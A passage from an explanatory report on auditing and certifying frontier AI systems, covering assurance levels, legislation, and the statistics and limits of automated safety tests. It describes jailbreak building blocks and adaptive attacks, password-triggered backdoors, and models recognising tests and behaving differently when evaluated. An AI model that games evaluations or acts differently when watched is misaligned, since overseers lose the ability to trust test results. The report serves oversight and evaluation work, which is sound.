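| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the models' internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests; check that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
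| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Monitor continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and the computer hardware | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams; attempts to defeat the auditors' own monitoring | Possibly late 2027 | Several million a year |

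Suppose a company says it never releases a model without its safety team's approval. At AAL-1 the auditors read the policy and ask managers how it works. At AAL-2 they look up the approvals for a sample of releases and repeat some of the tests behind them. At AAL-3 they follow each decision as the company makes it. They also check what the company used its computing power for, because a large unexplained amount could mean it has trained a model it did not disclose. At AAL-4 they assume the company may have forged its records, so they check the records against the hardware.

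In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1, auditors "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is the cautious wording of limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 review wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, auditors can make more direct statements, for example that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own release procedure.

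AAL-2 still relies on sampling and on the company's good faith. If a company runs 20 systems and one has a serious fault, auditors who examine four at random will miss it 80 percent of the time, and more often if the company steers them away from it. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

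The levels combine how deeply auditors look with how much they examine, which the Common Criteria keeps separate. AAL-1 covers one system, while AAL-3 covers the whole company. A hospital that wants an extremely thorough examination of the single model it uses has no obvious level to ask for. Brundage and colleagues combine depth and scope because they think a narrow audit can mislead people however deep it goes.

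### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole company.

Auditors can examine the wrong system. AI companies keep many versions of their models, including research models and custom versions for particular customers. Auditors might find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal tool with far broader permissions. The paper calls this portfolio blindness.

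The system can also change after the audit, a problem called configuration drift. A company might give its model a new tool, such as the ability to send emails, or relax a filter that blocks too many harmless questions. The audit then no longer describes what customers are using, even though the underlying model is the same.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe on its own. A model may refuse to plan a burglary but answer separate, innocent-looking questions about locks, alarms and a family's holiday dates. Software that splits the task into small steps and passes them to the model one at a time could still get the plan. Judging a system by its parts can also overstate the risk, since strong outside controls may keep a worrying model fairly safe.

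Finally, a company that protects its product well can still leave its secrets exposed. Its public service might have strict logins and monitoring for abuse, while the files that contain the model are on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies those files can run the model without any of the public safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

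Drift is the hardest of these for any fixed-term certificate to handle. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, and findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, to last longest and cost the least.

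This gives auditors and companies a reason to favour governance, even if customers care more about the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should state the model version and settings it depends on, and should lapse or drop a grade when either changes materially. That would deal with the problem in principle, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

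### Audits so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and Brundage and colleagues count that outside review among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, but no published audit appears to have claimed that level by early December. A company may have commissioned one privately, or an audit may have met the requirements without using the label.

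AVERI's own pilot, in August 2026, solved the narrower problem of keeping both the model and the test questions private during an audit. Developers don't want to hand over their models, and auditors don't want to reveal their questions, because a developer could train a model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden. Both sides approved the software, then loaded the encrypted model and questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

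AAL-2 depends on protections like these, and the pilot shows that they can work on a commercial model. But the pilot only ran a set of safety questions on one small model. AAL-2 also requires months of work examining the company's records, staff and other systems, and secure hardware won't make managers more willing to give auditors access to their files.

### Market access

The most powerful reward for passing an audit is permission to release the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He compared advanced AI to aircraft and wanted outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release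 of a model that failed.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verifiers, compares two milder proposals in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous release, while OpenAI's plan gives the government only an advisory role. Fathom describes the verifiers' work under the federal bill as a crash test of the product, not an audit of the company's paperwork.

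Crash tests are much better understood than AI evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and notes that people disagree about which risks matter most. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A compulsory test could make the public less careful if it misses dangers, or keep useful models off the market if it raises false alarms.

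These objections apply more to a good audit result than to a bad one, because a dangerous answer from a model is stronger evidence than a harmless one. A government could reasonably block a model because of a bad result in an AAL-1 audit, but it would have much less reason to declare a model safe because of a good one.

Any such rule would have to specify a required finding as well as a level. A company whose AAL-2 audit found it negligent would still satisfy a law that required only "an AAL-2 audit."

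### Protection from lawsuits

The legal weight that California's SB 813 gave a certificate changed considerably as the bill moved through the legislature. The original bill would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

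Supporters of this kind of exchange argue that it gives companies a reason to volunteer. But suppose a careless developer faces a $100 million claim that it has a 50 percent chance of losing, and the presumption would reduce that chance to 20 percent. The certificate would then be worth $30 million to the developer, at least fifty times the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit, so it could afford to approach many auditors until one agreed to certify it. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

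The bill didn't fully advance in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, which backed it, planned to change the type of legal protection. By June 2026 the bill had two grades. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standard would have recognised systems that went well beyond it. Specially designated auditors would have judged the advanced grade. AI safety groups supported this version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

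The law that the governor signed in September includes neither grade. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

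That is a sensible weight for a young profession, since a court can ask how deep the audit was and what it covered. Oddly, though, the wording refers to whether an audit "has been performed", not to its result. A developer could therefore cite an audit that went badly, although the other side's lawyers would presumably ask to see the findings.

### Procurement and insurance

Brundage and colleagues prefer to start with government purchasing. A health or defence department could require an audit at a set level, covering named risks, before buying an AI service. This wouldn't require a new industry-wide law, and the government would learn from its own contracts which requirements work. But some developers don't sell to governments, and the history of CMMI suggests that suppliers would aim for whatever level was required to win contracts.

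Insurance could avoid that cut-off, because an insurer can lower its price a little for each improvement. A company that moved from a weak AAL-1 audit to a strong one would then pay less, even if it never reached AAL-2. Some insurers have started to exclude AI harms from their ordinary policies, which should make companies look for AI-specific cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. They think insurance suits everyday failures in use better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

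### Voluntary promises and the first legal duty

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire auditors without any of these rewards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The published commitment is only to hire one, with no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could meet it by ordering a three-week test of a single model.

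Illinois went further in July, becoming the first state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers, starting in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must be audited every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine could therefore cost less than an AAL-2 audit and would be at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so large developers probably care more about the publicity.

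The audit covers compliance with the Illinois law, much of which requires a developer to write, publish and carry out its own safety framework. The auditor may therefore be checking the company against promises it chose itself, as in a SOC 2 examination. Brundage and colleagues see this as a wider problem, because existing laws contain few specific safety standards for an auditor to apply.

Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia ordered a study of whether to license independent verifiers, with a report due by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*). A bill that the New York State Assembly received in July would introduce third-party verification for large developers (New York State Assembly, 2026).

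### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act already bars companies from selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, without a conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, however, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so market access often depends on a first-party declaration. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed an outside check.

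The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The general-purpose models behind chatbots fall under separate rules that don't require a conformity assessment. Many of their developers have signed a voluntary EU code of practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company manages its most serious risks, and must report the results to the board. The code lets each company decide how to organise this work.

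The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance focuses on assessors. The government plans a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as steps towards certifying them professionally, along with an £11 million innovation fund. Certified assessors can still carry out shallow audits if clients won't pay for more, so buyers would also need to know how deep an audit was.

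### Who oversees the auditors

Avani Desai's question about who audits the AI auditors has several proposed answers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to reputation, noting that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Other auditors surely noticed the collapse, but the risk to its own reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those books.

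California's AB 1405, a companion to SB 813, creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. SB 813 also requires the state to set rules for suspending verifiers, on grounds including conflicts of interest and misleading reports. Verifiers will report each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at each company, so outsiders may struggle to notice a verifier who passes everyone.

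Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that several countries would recognise, modelled on the one for auditors of US public companies. It would be a nonprofit that could pay private-sector salaries, set standards subject to government approval, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Its most useful tool would be having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. This would show whether AAL-2 means the same thing at different firms, and catch auditors who are too harsh or too lenient.

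Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members worry about disasters from AI. An auditor with strong views on AI risk might be independent of the company but not impartial, and so might grade it too harshly. Repeated audits would test that suspicion better than arguing about auditors' beliefs.

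The proposed body could come under the influence of the industry or a single government. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would fund it from varied sources, let several governments appoint board members and reserve many seats for people outside AI and auditing. Some of the group have interests of their own because they work for organisations that test AI systems or sell assurance, including METR and AIUC. Few people without such ties have the necessary expertise, so an oversight body would also struggle to find independent staff.

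It would also take years to set up, while companies are choosing their auditors now. SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the verifier, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider that insufficient because the auditor may still hope to be hired again, and the experiment in Gujarat supports their concern. Yet their scheme doesn't require payment from another source until AAL-3, a level they describe as very difficult to carry out today. They called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies in the White House accord to hire auditors.

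## Alignment properties that automated tests can certify

Much of the evidence about how a model behaves will come from automated tests, because nobody can read a hundred thousand answers before each release. These tests can support certification of some alignment properties, as long as the claim is narrow and several conditions hold.

Automated tests can certify claims that software can check by counting results or reading a fixed setting. For example, a bank may want a certificate that its customer-service model rarely helps people commit fraud. The certifier could test the claim that "fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests get prohibited help", but software can't check a claim such as "the model is honest" by counting.

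The certifier must draw its test cases from a population it can describe. Customers' requests from last month are good evidence about next month's customers, but poor evidence about professional fraudsters. The scoring software must grade each answer correctly, or at least make mistakes at a known rate. The bank must also run the version the certifier tested, with the same instructions, tools and filters.

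The last condition is that the model behaves the same in the test as in ordinary use. A certifier can't assume this if the model can recognise a test. The assumption is safest when the test cases look just like everyday work, or when the property being certified is a setting the model can't change.

### Properties that fit

| Property | What software can count or read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
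| Logging switched on | The setting, and whether test actions appear in the log | Actions that bypass the log |
| Leakage of planted private data | Invented account numbers that turn up in answers | Reworded or encoded leaks |
| Compliance with a stop command | Actions an agent takes after the command, in set scenarios | Situations outside those scenarios |
| Guessing when ignorant | Wrong answers as a share of the questions missed | Questions unlike the buyer's |
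| Refusal on a defined set of hazards | Answers that a judge model classes as prohibited | The judge's mistakes |
| Resistance to a named set of attacks | Attacks that obtain prohibited help | Attackers who invent new ones |

Logging is the easiest property to certify, and the scripts that FedRAMP providers use for login settings would work well for it. The certifier reads the logging setting, has the agent carry out 100 test actions, and checks that the log has 100 matching entries.

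To test whether a model reveals private data, the certifier could plant 1,000 invented account numbers in documents the model can read, then ask questions that might prompt it to repeat them. A text search would find exact copies, so nobody would have to judge the answers. It would miss a number spelled out in words.

To test a stop command, the certifier could give an agent 600 tasks, send the command at a random moment in each, and search the log for later actions. Finding none would support a failure rate below 0.5 percent on tasks of that kind. If none of the tasks gave the agent a strong reason to continue, the certificate shouldn't cover tasks that do. A switch outside the model that cuts off its tools is easier to certify than the model's compliance, because it works whatever the model does.

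### What a clean run proves

If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent, which is about 3/n. Passing 3,000 trials with no failures therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

A model certified to fail on less than 0.1 percent of tasks could still fail nearly 10,000 times a year if it handles ten million tasks. The certifier would need 30,000 clean trials to lower that bound to 1,000 failures a year, and 300,000 to lower it to 100. One failure during testing doesn't rule out a certificate, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the certifier would need about 4,700 trials to certify a rate below 0.1 percent.

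#### Prompts that resemble each other

These figures assume independent trials, but a test builder can easily turn one prompt into dozens by changing a few words. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a widely used safety test, calls this "bulking".

Suppose a test has 3,000 prompts, made from 100 templates with 30 variants each. If results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, each group of 30 is equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1.94, independent trials. The whole test is then equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a system would fail roughly 150,000 times in ten million tasks.

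The certifier also cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. A cautious certifier could count each template as one trial, which gives a bound of 3 percent. Ghosh and colleagues suggest reporting how many original prompts and templates a benchmark contains, which would at least let buyers make this calculation.

#### Judges that make mistakes

Another AI model usually has to judge whether an answer gives prohibited help. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested one such judge for a draft benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The judge missed 17.1 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of acceptable answers (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

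If a judge misses violations at random, a clean run is only slightly weaker evidence. With a judge that catches 82.9 percent of violations, 3,000 clean trials count as about 2,490, which raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. But if the judge always misses one kind of violation, no number of trials will reveal it.

False alarms do more damage here, because this judge would flag about 890 of 3,000 answers from a flawless model. The certifier can in principle correct for them by calculating the true violation rate as (q − 0.297)/(0.829 − 0.297), where q is the share of answers the judge flags. Across the 39 systems in the draft benchmark, the judge flagged 39.9 percent of answers to attack prompts, which corresponds to a true rate of about 19 percent.

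The same correction fails on the ordinary prompts. The judge flagged 20.1 percent of those answers, fewer than its false-alarm rate alone would produce, so the formula gives a negative number of violations. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on ordinary prompts than on attacks, so a certifier has to measure a judge's errors on the kind of answers the certificate will cover.

The choice of judge matters too. Another judge that Goel and colleagues tried wrongly flagged only 1.3 percent of acceptable answers but missed 84.8 percent of violations. A developer that could choose its own judge would have a strong incentive to pick that one.

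Having people check every flagged answer would remove most false alarms, but the test would no longer be fully automatic. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the remedies that MLCommons had not adopted.

#### Trying again until a pass

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If its developer can run ten fresh tests of that size and publish only the best, the chance of publishing a clean result rises to 40 percent. Repeating an automated test in this way is like shopping for a lenient assessor, but it costs much less.

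A certifier that allows ten attempts can compensate for the extra chances to pass by luck by requiring about 5,300 clean trials on each attempt. It should also publish the number of attempts. MLCommons doesn't let developers run its official test on demand.

### Very rare failures

For some failures, a rate of 0.1 percent is far too high. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed why testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take about 342 years.

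Language models are quicker to test than aircraft. At one cent per trial, the 3 million failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate below one in a million would cost $30,000. It is harder to find 3 million independent prompts that represent real use, and a judge accurate enough to score the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 acceptable answer in 1,000 would leave people with 3,000 false alarms to read.

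A model and its filter may miss the same requests, just as two automated FedRAMP checks can miss the same flaw, so adding a filter doesn't avoid the problem of verifying very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several separately written programs side by side. Testing can't confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates, because that would take as many trials as testing the combined system.

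Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a related conclusion the same year. If someone with no strong initial view about a program sees it run for a given time without failing, they should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing. After 3,000 clean tasks, the odds of another 3,000 are about even, and the odds of another ten million are very poor. For a failure that must never happen, such as helping someone start a pandemic, a certifier needs evidence beyond a clean test.

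### AILuminate, a test with grades

AILuminate is the most developed attempt to turn test results into a grade for buyers. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and hate. Contractors wrote 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons split at random into a practice set and a secret official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard.

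Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. The other half imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each conversation is a single question and answer.

Several AI models judge the answers together. MLCommons keeps the models' identities secret so that a developer can't use the same ones as a filter and get a perfect score. Three people labelled each answer in a sample used to train and check the judges, and the majority label was taken as correct. The judges apply written rules, which sometimes require less than a buyer might expect. For example, medical, legal, financial or election advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

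#### How the grades work

The top grade has a fixed threshold, while the others depend on a reference score. MLCommons sets that score by taking the two best-scoring small, openly available models and using the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | If the reference score is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 percent or less | 0.1 percent or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1 percent |
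| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1 to 3 percent |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3 to 6 percent |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6 percent or more |

A model can earn MLCommons' Excellent grade with up to 12 violations in 12,000 answers. Even with a perfect judge and independent prompts, a model with 12 violations could have a true violation rate of 0.16 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, MLCommons would have to set the limit at 6 violations. Grades for single hazards are less certain because each is based on only 1,000 prompts. A model with one violation for a hazard earns Excellent, but its true rate could be nearly 0.5 percent.

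Ghosh and colleagues found that the judges' mistakes were the largest source of error they observed, and they acknowledge that the uncertainty around a score can span several grades. Any scheme that converts scores into letter grades has this problem. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), which describes its data as preliminary, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for a score of 81 and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79, and a buyer could easily read too much into the two-point difference.

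AILuminate's relative scale protects against grade inflation. As small open models improve, a system has to improve too or its grade will fall. This should prevent the crowding at the top seen in the EU's old energy labels. Car safety ratings, which MLCommons cites as a success, also became crowded at the top, with five-star cars reaching more than 86 percent of one large market.

The drawback is that a grade no longer corresponds to a particular failure rate. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the grade boundaries imply a reference score of about 15.4 percent, so a system could earn Good even if the judge flagged 23 percent of its answers. A certificate should give the failure rate alongside the grade.

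#### Results and current status

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English-language grades for 15 systems. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The Poor grade went to OLMo, an older model with less safety training that MLCommons had included as a control, which suggests that the test can separate weak systems from strong ones. Two Mistral models were Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so a certificate for the filtered version wouldn't apply if a company switched the filter off.

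All 15 systems date from 2024, so their grades are not evidence about models such as GPT-6 Astra. In June 2026 MLCommons was still offering version 1.0 of the safety test and a draft of the jailbreak test, which it had planned to finish by the end of March. It describes the draft's judge as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

A certification scheme may follow. In February MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would condense test results into a risk label for buyers. Its backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme would offer practice tests to guide developers as they adjust their models, then an official test.

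Practice can make a model safer, but it can also teach the model the style of the questions. In version 1.0, the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, though the licence forbids training on the practice set. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official test to check for overfitting. Much worse results on the new prompts would suggest that a model had overfitted.

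### Resistance to a named set of attacks

Goel and colleagues graded the safety of 39 openly available systems, both on ordinary prompts and under attacks meant to defeat their safeguards. Under attack, 35 systems got a lower grade and none got a higher one.

The score depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. If 2 of 20 attacks succeed 60 percent of the time and the other 18 succeed 5 percent of the time, the average success rate is 10.5 percent. But an attacker who knows the best attack will succeed 60 percent of the time. Adding more weak attacks to the test would lower the average without making the system safer. A certificate should therefore also give the success rate of the strongest attack.

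The research organisation FAR.AI used a much larger set in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role play, fake authority and text in code, which can be combined into more than 100 million variants. They tested each model on 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including chemical weapons and hacking.

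| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The test clearly separates the models. Against Grok 4.5, random combinations succeeded 6 percent of the time and the experts' combinations 77 percent, although both used the same building blocks. A certificate therefore has to describe the population of combinations tested.

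The two clean results are impressive but limited. If the 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, the upper bound on the share of universal jailbreaks is 0.3 percent by the 3/n rule, so a set of 100 million variants could still contain up to 300,000. The expert trials make that many less likely, but Timm and colleagues warn that passing "does not guarantee a secure model".

They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be much stronger. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A fixed attack also becomes more dangerous when repeated. If it works 1 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A certificate of attack resistance should state how many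 attempts the testers made per request and whether they could adapt their attacks to the model's replies.

### Guessing when ignorant

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can say so or make something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. It calculates a "hallucination rate" from the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model misses 100 questions, giving 59 wrong answers and declining the other 41, its rate is 59 percent.

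Artificial Analysis reported that rate in November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, its figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent, the lowest in its *All evaluations*. Chance can't explain the gap, because sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way even if GPT-6.2 Astra had missed only 500 questions.

This property suits a certificate because the test questions have known answers and models differ widely on it. It can also improve quickly. When the test began in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

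But a model can easily achieve a low rate by declining every question. In an earlier 2026 list from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little. The certificate must therefore also include accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also combines the two in an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, their hallucination rates of 11 and 50 percent imply that Carbon is right on about 59 percent of questions and wrong on 5 percent, while Opus is right on about 65 percent and wrong on 17 percent. The better choice may depend on the use, since a hospital might prefer Carbon for its fewer wrong answers even if a novelist looking for ideas would prefer Opus.

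A hallucination rate also means little without the name of the test. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 4.2 percent on OpenAI's own test. The models differ, but the gap between 4.2 and 59 percent probably has more to do with the questions and the counting method.

### From a test result to a certificate

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its 4.2 percent figure to 2 percent within hours of announcing the model in September 2026, then changed it back the same day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, the surrounding software and the run.

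Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report didn't even give the number of test items. With 500 items, error rates of 2 and 4.2 percent would mean 10 and 21 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 items, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The same announcement included a test result for a version that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI raised the hacking score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, then said the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that wasn't commercially available. A company that wants an impressive capability score has a reason to test the strongest setting, and one that wants a good refusal rate might test the most cautious setting and sell a less cautious one.

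MLCommons requires a developer that advertises an AILuminate result to sell the system with the same weights, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested. A violation can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons also periodically retests systems, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

A certificate should expire even if the model stays the same, because the model's users change and attackers learn new methods. Three months would be a reasonable term for a customer-service model, and is also how often AIUC-1 requires outside testing.

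For the bank, the certifier could draw 3,000 payment-related requests at random from recent messages, taking no more than one from each customer. Suppose the judge misses 17 percent of violations, people check everything it flags, and they find no real failures. The certificate could then read:

*Version 4.2 of the assistant, with the instructions, tools and filters recorded on 1 December 2026, gives prohibited help with fraud in fewer than 0.12 percent of payment-related requests like those the bank's customers sent in October and November 2026. Confidence: 95 percent, from one test of 3,000 requests. Expires on 1 March 2027, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools or filters.*

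A bank that expects a million such requests before March would still have to plan for up to 1,200 failures.

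## Alignment properties that automated tests cannot certify

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that exceeded pollution limits on the road despite meeting them in laboratory tests. Every vehicle sold in the country needs a federal certificate of conformity, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB. The cars' software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Because those readings closely matched the official test procedure, the software could switch on the full emissions controls for the test and reduce them afterwards. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The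 US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected vehicles, including Audis and Porsches.

Running more bench tests on Volkswagen's cars would have produced more clean results and made the certifier more confident in a false conclusion. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software through independent analysis. EPA (2015) then warned manufacturers in a letter that it might also test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use.

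This repair works for cars because engineers can measure exhaust on an ordinary road. There was also software to find and a company to punish, Volkswagen, which agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Developers train models on text that includes writing about AI testing, and then reward answers that score well. If signs of a test help predict which answers will score well, training can teach the model to use them. An inspector would find no separate test-detecting routine to remove, and the developer could sell the model in good faith. The signs could be anything in the text, such as an implausibly tidy request or an invented company name, so testers can't list them all.

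### Four claims that fail

| Claim | Why a clean test can't establish it |
|---|---|
| The model never helps anyone make a chemical weapon | The test covers a tiny share of possible requests |
| The model has no hidden aims | Models with different aims can give the same answers |
| The model behaves as well when it treats the consequences as real | It may treat the test as a test |
| The next version will be as safe | Nobody has tested that version |

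A test can refute the claim that a model never gives harmful answers by finding one, but no number of harmless answers can confirm it. Researchers can train a model to behave differently when a request contains a password, and there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight letters. A tester who tried a million at random would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. If none worked, the 3/n rule would correctly put the failure rate for random passwords below 3 in a million, but anyone who knew the password could trigger the behaviour every time.

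### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. The term does not imply consciousness. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model transcripts of both and asking which is which. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

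In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Its own benchmark has 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The 12 models it examined scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones.

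Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on details of the method. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. A set of questions that worked well on one model could also understate another's score by up to 0.08.

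Models also misclassify real use as a test. In one part of the study, models from three companies labeled real coding sessions "evaluation" about half the time. A certifier therefore has to worry both about models that behave differently in tests and about models that treat real work as a test.

### What changes when a model treats a task as a test

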